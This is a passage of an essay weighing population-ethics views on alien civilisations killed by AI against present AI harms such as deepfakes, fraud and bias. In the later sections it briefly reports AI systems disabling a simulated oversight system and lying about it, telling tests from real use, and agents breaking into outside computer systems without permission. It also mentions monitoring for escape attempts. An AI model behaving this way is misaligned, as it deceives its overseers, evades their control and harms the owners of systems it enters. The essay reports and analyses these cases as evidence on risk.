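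However, on the same figures, helping would be better than killing. Raising a trillion lives from −10 to 100 would be worth eleven times as much as preventing them. An AI that killed only its makers would also leave the wild animals to suffer, with nobody able to help them. A person whose life is going badly may still want to live, so killing them can wrong them even if it reduces total suffering.

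### Does it matter here how many died elsewhere?

Most of us assume that we can compare two options by looking only at what they change. Philosophers call this principle separability. If $X$ and $Y$ are two possible populations, $Z$ is a population that exists either way, and $\succ$ means "is better than", then

$$X + Z \succ Y + Z \iff X \succ Y$$

The total and critical-level views satisfy this, because $Z$ adds the same amount to both sides, but the average view doesn't. Whether a new child would raise or lower the average depends on how well everyone else has lived, including the ancient Egyptians. It seems absurd that their lives should affect whether a couple ought to have a child. Wilkinson traces this Egyptology objection to Jeff McMahan in 1981 and Parfit in 1984.

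The objection is even stronger when it involves dead aliens. Suppose that 100 million civilisations had ten billion members each, whose lifetime welfare would average 100 if their AI spared them and 50 if it killed them. A couple on Earth could have a child with a lifetime welfare of 75. The child would raise the average for the universe if AI killed the aliens, but lower it if AI spared them. On the average view, then, the destruction of 100 million civilisations would turn having the child from a mistake into an improvement.

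### How a large background changes the average view

Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in the published version of their paper, show that in practice the average view is much closer to a critical-level view than it looks. They call everyone who exists whatever we choose the background population. If it contains $n$ people with an average welfare of $c$, adding someone with welfare $w$ changes the average by

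$$\frac{w - c}{n + 1}$$

When $n$ is enormous, adding or removing a few people hardly changes the denominator. Ranking options by the average is then equivalent to ranking them by the sum of $w - c$, the critical-level formula with the background average as the critical level $c$.

In the example of the ten billion, the missing trillion added nothing to the loss on the average view as long as nobody else existed. If we add a background of $10^{20}$ individuals with an average welfare of 0, the destruction lowers the average by only about a millionth of a point, but the missing trillion account for 99.5% of that drop, as they do of the loss on the total view.

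If everyone else had an average welfare of 120 instead, the trillion good lives would lower the average. Under the average view, Tarsney and Thomas's formula then implies that the destruction would be an improvement if the background population were at least about 26 billion.

Variable-value views, on which each extra life adds less value than the one before, also come to resemble critical-level views when the background population is large. Several egalitarian views come to resemble prioritarian ones, which add up welfare after giving extra weight to the badly off. But a view that gives people less weight the better off they are compared with everyone else can make it bad to add excellent lives if enough slightly better ones already exist. Tarsney and Thomas call this the Snobbish Conclusion and say that it seems crazy to them.

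The background population is probably very large even if there are no aliens. Tarsney and Thomas conservatively estimate that $6.6 \times 10^{17}$ mammals have lived on Earth since the dinosaurs died out. Weighting them by lifespan and cortical neurons reduces this to about $10^{13}$, still a thousand times the number of humans alive today.

To see what this implies for human survival, they imagine ten billion people alive now with a welfare of 1, and $10^{17}$ future people with a welfare of 2 who will exist only if we avoid a catastrophe. The table shows how much average welfare the present generation should be willing to give up to reduce the chance of the catastrophe by one in 10,000.

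| View | Background, with average welfare 0 | Worthwhile sacrifice per person |
|---|---|---|
| Average | Nobody | 0.0002 |
| Average | $10^{13}$ | 0.4 |
| Average | $10^{20}$ | 2,000 |
| Critical-level ($c = 0$) | Any size | 2,000 |

(These figures scale up exchange rates that Tarsney and Thomas give for very small changes. A sacrifice of 2,000 is far more than anyone in the example has to give, so it only shows that much smaller reductions in risk would still justify a large sacrifice.)

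The background of $10^{20}$ could consist of past vertebrates on Earth, or of 1,000 alien civilisations as large as ours might become. Both dead and living civilisations belong in the background, because nothing we do affects either. On the average view, then, the number of civilisations that AI has destroyed, and how well they lived, could affect how important human survival is. If they were numerous and far happier than we will ever be, our survival would lower the average. Tarsney and Thomas say that if aliens make up most of the background, its average welfare could be very high, very low or anything in between.

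A defender of the average view could try to ignore everything outside our causal future, the part of the universe that we can still affect. Tarsney and Thomas reply that this abandons the idea of making the world as a whole better, and that it can set people with the same values against each other. In their example, Ann (our name for her) chooses first. She can create either one person with welfare 0, who dies before Bob chooses, or one with welfare −1, who is still alive after he does. Bob can then create either three people with welfare 5 each or one with welfare 6.

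If Ann creates the person with welfare 0, Bob sees only his own options and creates one person at 6, so Ann's average is 3. If she creates the person at −1, Bob does better by creating three people at 5, so her average is 3.5. She therefore creates the person at −1. Both would have preferred the person at 0 followed by three at 5, which gives Ann an average of 3.75 and Bob an average of 5.

### From Egyptology to fanaticism

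Wilkinson's 2023 paper uses the intuition behind the Egyptology objection to defend fanaticism, a much less popular idea. Fanaticism, in this sense, is the claim that for any good we could have for certain, any chance above zero of some sufficiently larger good would be better. For example, we should take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving some vast number of lives rather than save one life for sure.

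Wilkinson's argument takes into account our uncertainty about events we can't affect, such as how well people lived in ancient Egypt. It would work equally well with the fate of alien civilisations. Suppose that these events are independent of our choice, and that extremely good and extremely bad values for them are not too unlikely. If we are uncertain enough about the rest of the universe, the small, certain benefit of the safe option hardly changes the chance that the universe's total value reaches any given level. A tiny chance of an enormous benefit can then raise that chance by at least as much at every level, and by more at some levels.

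The risky option is therefore better once we include the rest of the universe, because it then stochastically dominates the other option, meaning it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some. If independent events elsewhere shouldn't affect how we rank our options, the risky option is also better without them. To reject fanaticism, we would have to let the decision to save the one life depend on our uncertainty about Egyptians or dead aliens.

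A simpler version of the argument fails because it applies separability even when the background is not independent of the choice. Russell (2021) examines arguments of this kind in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, and Wilkinson illustrates Russell's objection with a coin toss. Suppose a gamble has a 1/2 chance of paying 2, a 1/4 chance of paying 4, and so on. One option gives you this gamble if the coin lands heads, and the other gives you it if the coin lands tails, so they are equally good. If a second payout that always equals the heads option's payout is added to both, the heads option pays double on heads and nothing on tails, while the tails option pays out a single gamble either way.

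| Probability | Heads option plus payout | Tails option plus payout |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1/4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1/8 | 8 | 8 |
| 1/16 | 16 | 16 |

Adding the same payout to two equally good options makes the tails option better by stochastic dominance. Wilkinson avoids this problem by requiring the background to be independent of the options, which the extra payout is not.

But even this weaker principle implies nearly everything that follows from always maximising expected value. People who find fanaticism absurd could take that as a reason to reject the principle, but *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (Tarsney 2023) argues that we can't fully satisfy the intuitions against fanaticism.

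### If we are the only ones

Parfit (2017) writes in *On What Matters* that if we are the only rational beings in the universe, "it matters even more whether we shall have descendants or successors". Whether this is true depends on which theory of value is correct.

On the total and critical-level views, a trillion good lives add the same value whether or not anyone lives elsewhere. Our survival could still matter more if we are alone, because nobody else would settle the stars we leave empty. If another civilisation would fill them with equally good lives, our extinction would reduce the total number of lives by less.

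On the average view, whether our survival matters more if we are alone depends on what "matters more" means. Suppose that ten billion people have a welfare of 100, and that a trillion descendants would have 200. If nobody else exists in the universe, the descendants raise the average by 99 points. If there are also $10^{20}$ individuals at 0, they raise it by two millionths of a point. So our survival makes a bigger difference to the value of the universe if we are alone. But the background population shrinks the effect of helping people who are alive now by a larger factor. Survival therefore becomes more important relative to present welfare when the universe is crowded, as the table of sacrifices shows, which is the opposite of what Parfit's remark suggests.

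The remark fits variable-value views better, because the first trillion lives in an empty universe would add more than another trillion in a full one. It fits best if there is some special value in the universe containing rational life at all. Suppose that this is worth an extra amount $K$, and that each of $n$ other civilisations has an independent probability $s$ of surviving. Our survival then adds an expected

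$$K(1-s)^n$$

because it makes this difference only if all the others die. If we are alone, it adds the full $K$. With ten others that each have a 50% chance, it adds about a thousandth of $K$. If their AIs had killed all ten and left no rational beings behind, it would add the full $K$ again, provided that what matters is whether rational life continues and not whether it ever existed.

Parfit also hopes that some of our successors might live lives that give everyone, including those who suffered most, reason to be glad that the universe exists. He doesn't think this would justify past suffering. If such lives are possible, a civilisation that ends early loses the chance to make its history worthwhile in this sense. No calculation of welfare so far has included that loss.

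### What if infinitely many civilisations die?

Bostrom explains in *Infinite Ethics* that a universe with infinitely many civilisations would contain infinite positive and infinite negative value, and that adding or subtracting a finite amount does not change an infinite quantity. The loss of 100.5 trillion on the total view would then not change the total. Steven0461 gives a simpler example in *Infinities In Ethics*, that there will be infinitely many whales whether or not we save the whales.

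We also couldn't compare two such universes by adding up their losses. Number the civilisations 1, 2, 3 and so on. In universe A, AI destroys those whose numbers end in 0. In universe B, it destroys all except those ending in 1. B seems much worse, since AI destroys nine civilisations in ten instead of one in ten, including every one destroyed in A. But the losses add up to infinity in both. We could also pair the destroyed civilisations in A one to one with those in B, and do the same with the survivors. If it doesn't matter which civilisation is which, the two universes should be equally good.

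We could instead compare the share of civilisations destroyed in larger and larger regions of space, which would make B worse. But then rearranging a universe's civilisations in space could change its value without making anyone's life better or worse. The share also wouldn't change if one civilisation died, or a billion. Bostrom thinks the available repairs work only partly and have serious side effects, and Joe Carlsmith's essay *On infinite ethics* cites proofs that we must give up some otherwise plausible principles.

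Tarsney and Wilkinson, in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, are more optimistic about decisions. On many ways of extending the total view, if we can affect only a finite part of the universe, we can ignore the rest. We would then compare only what differs between the two outcomes, so the death of one civilisation would again be a loss of 100.5 trillion. They concede that our actions could have infinite effects, though this is improbable, and nobody has worked out what to do in that case. The method also can't compare universes A and B, which differ in infinitely many places.

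## How should such losses weigh against the harm AI does today?

On several of the theories in the last section, the death of one unknown civilisation would be worse than everything AI has done to people on Earth. It doesn't follow that anyone should do anything about it, because how bad an event is doesn't settle how much reason we have to act. The eruption that buried Pompeii was a disaster, but no money spent on it now could save the people it killed.

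### Size, credence and influence

We can roughly compare reasons for action by multiplying three quantities: how bad the loss would be (size), how probable we think it is (credence), and the share of it that our action would prevent (influence).

$$\text{expected benefit} = \text{size} \times \text{credence} \times \text{influence}$$

The table applies this to three problems. The 100 million dead civilisations are the total implied by Garrett's figures, with ten billion members each. The 10% is the median answer in the AI Impacts survey, which also covered severe disempowerment. The fraud is invented, and so are the influence figures for it and for extinction.

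| Problem | Size | Credence | Influence | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilisations that AI has already destroyed | $10^{18}$ deaths | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Human extinction through AI | 8 billion deaths | 10% | 1 in 100,000 | 8,000 lives saved |
| A fraud that will rob 1,000 people | 1,000 thefts | 100% | 1 in 10 | 100 thefts prevented |

The first row is zero even on the assumption that all 100 million civilisations certainly died. Including the trillions of people who would have lived later doesn't change this, because any finite number multiplied by zero is zero. A charity that moved its money from helping fraud victims to helping the dead aliens would fail to prevent 100 thefts and gain nothing. We may still have reason to regret the aliens' deaths, but we have no reason to divert help to them.

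A radio warning could in principle reach civilisations that are alive now. But on Garrett's figures only one or two exist at a time, and each lasts 200 years at most, so a warning could arrive in time only if one were within about 200 light years. The chance of that is well below one in 10,000 (a rough estimate, not Garrett's), and we don't yet know what advice to send.

Some philosophers think we should consider what our choices are evidence of, as well as what they cause. According to evidential decision theory, we should choose the act we would be most pleased to learn we had chosen. If other civilisations reasoned much as we do, then being careful with AI ourselves would suggest that many of them were careful too, which would be good news. But our care wouldn't have saved them, and nobody knows how closely their decisions resembled ours. Even if we accept this theory, all it adds is another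 reason for caution on Earth.

### Alien deaths as evidence about our own risk

Past alien losses could matter in practice only as evidence about our own future, which we can still affect. If AI usually destroys the civilisations that build it, we are probably in more danger than we thought.

Garrett argues from the short lifetimes of other civilisations that Earth urgently needs AI regulation. Whether that inference is justified depends on how much the evidence should change our estimate of the danger.

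Suppose someone starts with a 10% probability, or odds of 1 to 9, that AI destroys a typical civilisation that builds it. They would update on new evidence by multiplying those odds by its likelihood ratio.

| Likelihood ratio | New odds | New probability | Evidence that would justify the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 9 | 10% | Anything equally probable whether or not AI is usually lethal |
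| 2 | 2 to 9 | 18% | An empty sky, if there was an even chance that other civilisations had arisen, and if we would see all those that survived AI and none that died of it |
| 10 | 10 to 9 | 53% | One AI builder, picked at random and found dead by its own AI, if "usually lethal" means that 90% die this way and the alternative is 9% |

Nobody has found a dead builder, so the only evidence of this kind is the silence. To see what ratio it supports, let $c$ be the probability, before looking at the sky, that other civilisations have arisen in the galaxy. If none has, the sky is silent whatever AI does. If some have, let $a$ be the chance of silence when AI usually destroys its makers, and $b$ the chance of silence when it usually doesn't. Then

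$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{(1-c) + c\,a}{(1-c) + c\,b}$$

The ranges used by Sandberg and colleagues put $c$ at about 56%. The next table uses that value.

| What we would see | $a$ | $b$ | Likelihood ratio | 10% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All survivors, but no civilisation that AI destroyed | 1 | 0 | 2.3 | 20% |
| Survivors half the time, but no civilisation that AI destroyed | 1 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 13% |
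| Neither | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10% |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10% |
| The AIs that killed their makers, but no survivors | 0 | 1 | 0.44 | 5% |

The evidence supports a ratio close to 1. An AI that spreads should be about as visible whether or not it has killed its makers, and surviving civilisations may soon stop being visible. Even the most favourable assumptions give a ratio of only 2.3.

A ratio of 10 would require us to be at least 90% sure, before looking, both that other civilisations had arisen and that we would see the survivors. Garrett meets the first condition by assuming that other civilisations arise, which sets $c$ at 1. People who accept the self-indication assumption can argue for a value close to 1. But a high $c$ raises the probability of every disaster that leaves no trace, not just destruction by AI.

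Even an increase from 10% to 20% would change few decisions. A treaty that cut the risk by a tenth would lower a 10% risk by one percentage point and a 20% risk by two. Most people who think a two-point reduction justifies the treaty would probably think a one-point reduction does too.

### Extinction as a concern without aliens

Garrett may well be right that AI needs regulation urgently. The reasons he draws from Earth, such as the speed of AI development and its military uses, don't depend on the Drake equation.

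The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) examines the danger without mentioning other civilisations. More than 100 experts contributed to it, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. According to the report, people could lose control of AI if three conditions hold: the AI can undermine human control, it tends to use that ability harmfully, and people deploy it where it has the opportunity.

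Laboratory experiments provide some evidence on the first two conditions. In one experiment, models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight system and then made false statements about what they had done. Models have also begun to distinguish tests from real use, so a test may miss dangerous behaviour. Based on evidence published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems couldn't yet cause a severe loss of control. They report that experts disagree widely about whether later systems could.

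In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) argues that such disagreement is no reason to set the danger aside. The worse a failure would be, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it. He suggests commercial aviation as a very crude standard, with roughly one serious accident per ten million flights, and thinks an acceptable risk to the whole species should be lower. A 10% chance is a million times higher than the aviation rate.

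One objection is that this rule would let anyone block anything by describing a terrible enough outcome. Price accepts that this could happen when the probabilities are tiny, but replies that leading AI researchers give probabilities that are far from tiny. His rule is more convincing as a reason to investigate a danger than as a guide to how much money to spend on it, because it leaves out how much influence the spending would have.

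### What harm is AI doing now?

Sexual deepfakes, which are realistic fake sexual images or videos of real people, are among the better-documented harms. Anyone can now make them with cheap apps. Bengio and colleagues report that in a survey of over 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2% said somebody had made intimate images of them without their consent. The true share could be higher, because victims may not know the images exist. One study estimated that 96% of deepfake videos are pornographic, and most of the apps that digitally undress people explicitly target women. Schools have reported pupils using these apps on classmates.

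Fraudsters also use AI to copy voices and faces. Bengio and colleagues describe executives who transferred millions to impostors and ordinary people who sent smaller sums to someone posing as a relative. In one study, listeners mistook a cloned voice for the real speaker 80% of the time. Nobody has a reliable total for these frauds, partly because embarrassed victims don't report them.

Monthly reports of incidents involving AI-generated content have shown a large rise since 2021, according to a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Because the monitor counts reported events, the rise could reflect more harm, more press coverage or both.

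Discriminatory decisions are harder still to count, partly because a person who is refused a loan can't tell from their own case that the bank's model discriminates. Suppose a model wrongly refuses 12% of good borrowers in one group and 10% in another. Among 100,000 good borrowers in the first group, that is 2,000 more refusals than at the second group's rate. The 2026 safety report doesn't cover bias, although the 2025 edition did.

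About 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week, or roughly 490,000 people, show signs of an acute mental health crisis such as psychosis or mania. This figure counts people who may be at risk, whether or not the chatbot has harmed them. Bengio and colleagues find no clear evidence that chatbots cause any particular mental illness, and people who are already vulnerable tend to use them more. However, some studies suggest that chatbots can strengthen delusions in such people, and journalists have reported individual cases of psychosis and suicide.

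We don't always know how to prevent a documented harm. In one study, warning labels on AI-generated videos raised the share that people correctly identified from 10.7% to 21.6%, so most people were still fooled. Labels also don't help someone whose classmates know the images are fake and share them anyway. Filtering sexual content out of the data used to train image models looks more promising. The effects of these interventions are modest, but researchers can measure them and try something else if they are too small.

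In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their AI agents had entered outside organisations' computer systems without permission. These break-ins are present-day harms, but they are also examples of AI acting against its makers' wishes, which people who fear a loss of control have warned about. Until then, much of the evidence for such behaviour had come from laboratory tests. The incidents fell far short of a permanent loss of control, but they gave investigators real cases to study.

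### The dispute over distraction

Even if talk about extinction does no direct harm, it could draw attention away from people whom AI is hurting now. The journal Nature made this charge in a 2023 editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. The editorial argued that the idea of an all-powerful machine makes nations compete to build it, which brings technology companies investment and weakens the case for regulating them. It also argued that the idea lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate and leaves other communities out.

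Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies the social harms of AI, has called the extinction story a diversion by people investing heavily in AI companies. In a 2024 paper, she and the philosopher Émile Torres argued that developers of general-purpose AI use the language of safety to avoid accountability for systems that harm marginalised groups. They wanted researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead, which engineers can test properly.

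Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, pointed out that experts had warned about AI's present dangers for many years before the famous warnings about extinction. The University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today* reports that academic ethicists complain similarly about industry leaders and the reporters who give them a platform.

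*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) adds that a global priority should be urgent as well as important, and that industry leaders should shut down their data centres at once if they really believed that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone. This is a fair challenge to the leaders. But a distant danger can also be urgent if preparing for it takes a long time, and Bengio and colleagues think that managing a loss of control could require a great deal of preparation.

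In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Torben Swoboda and colleagues break the critics' case into four claims: that talk of existential risk attracts money to AI, lets executives dominate the policy debate, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to regulate future systems instead of present ones.

They find little support for any of the four. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold, to $25.2 billion, but they think the release of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the fear. Executives in the tobacco and energy industries also dominated policy debates, usually by playing down the dangers. California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models.

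These examples show that present harms still received attention, but not how much more they would have received if nobody had talked about extinction. Swoboda and colleagues concede that some trade-offs are real. Cleaning biased material out of training data, for instance, might help people now but do little to prevent extinction. One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which published an open letter in 2023 calling for a six-month pause in AI development, so they aren't all neutral. The critics aren't neutral either, since many had spent years working on present harms.

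### An experiment on public concern

The best evidence on distraction comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. They registered their hypotheses in advance, so they couldn't choose them to fit the results.

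They divided participants into four groups. Three each read five headlines with short introductions, either about AI as a threat to humanity, its immediate harms or its benefits, and the fourth read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second and third experiments, they also rated how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

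Reading about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The distraction hypothesis predicts that it would also make them less concerned about immediate harms. The table shows their ratings of those harms.

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change after reading about existential risk | Significant after correction for multiple tests? |
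|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| Capability | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | No |
| Likelihood | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | No |
| Likelihood | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | Borderline |
| Impact | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | No |

Only one of these changes was a decrease, and it narrowly missed statistical significance and didn't recur in the larger third experiment. In every group of that experiment, people also thought AI was more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

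These experiments are good evidence that reading a few alarming headlines doesn't make people care less about present harm, but they didn't test the effect of years of such headlines. People can also report more worry about every problem at once on a rating scale, whereas a foundation can't spend the same million pounds on two problems. The critics worry mainly about decisions such as how funders divide their money, which laws parliaments find time for and what young researchers choose to study, and the experiments didn't examine these. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as open questions. It cites work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can leave documented harms in a "visibility gap".

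In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said only that discussing long-term risks doesn't automatically draw attention away from present ones.

People who fear extinction may have a tactical reason to talk about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested campaign messages on 1,063 people. They conclude that the public becomes more concerned about AI when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health, and that warnings of extinction haven't led to lasting public action. Several of them work for campaign groups, which have a practical interest in knowing which messages work.

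### Three ways to set priorities

One view gives priority to identifiable victims. A girl whose classmates have made fake nude pictures of her can say what happened, who did it and what would help. Many present harms are also wrongs that particular people are still committing, and the duty to stop wronging somebody doesn't compete with good causes in the ordinary way. A company couldn't excuse a discriminatory hiring system by donating to research on superintelligence.

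This view is less convincing when applied to money that isn't owed to a particular victim. An AI catastrophe in the next few decades would kill many people who are alive now. They matter as much as anyone else, even though we can't say in advance which of them a precaution will save. We accept aircraft safety rules without knowing which passengers they will save.

A second view gives priority to whatever has the greatest expected value. In the first table, work on extinction did well because it was assumed to remove one part in 100,000 of the risk, which saved 8,000 lives on average. If it removed one part in a billion, it would save less than one. Counting a trillion future lives as well, as the total view would, multiplies the benefit by only about 125. So uncertainty about how much the work reduces the risk can matter more than the choice between theories of value, and nobody has measured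 that reduction for any programme. Nordmann's complaint that speculation wastes scarce ethical concern is strongest where the effect of the work is this uncertain.

A third view is that we often don't have to choose, because the same safeguards reduce both present harm and the risk of extinction. Brauner and Chan, in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, suggest that work on current problems may also prevent extinction. Price thinks regulators must deal with both kinds of risk, and that studying them together avoids wasteful specialisation. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that existing AI can make other existential risks worse through its effects on politics and society. For instance, a convincing fake recording of a general could make a crisis between nuclear powers harder to calm.

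How far the two purposes overlap depends on the safeguard.

| Safeguard | Use against present harm | Use against catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory reporting of incidents | Shows how common fraud and deepfakes are | Reveals agents that act without permission |
| Limits on releasing models that anyone can download and alter | Makes it harder to remove protections against sexual images | Makes it harder to remove protections against help with biological weapons |
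| Monitoring what AI agents do | Catches costly mistakes and break-ins | Catches attempts to escape control |
| Filtering sexual images out of training data | Makes deepfakes harder to produce | Very little |
| Testing whether an AI can copy itself to other computers | Very little | Gives early warning |

The first three safeguards are worth considering whichever kind of harm someone worries about more, although limits on downloadable models would also hamper researchers who can't afford to build their own. The last two could compete for the same engineers. A regulator with only one team would have to decide whether the filter's more measurable benefit to people now outweighed the chance that a test would give warning of something far worse.
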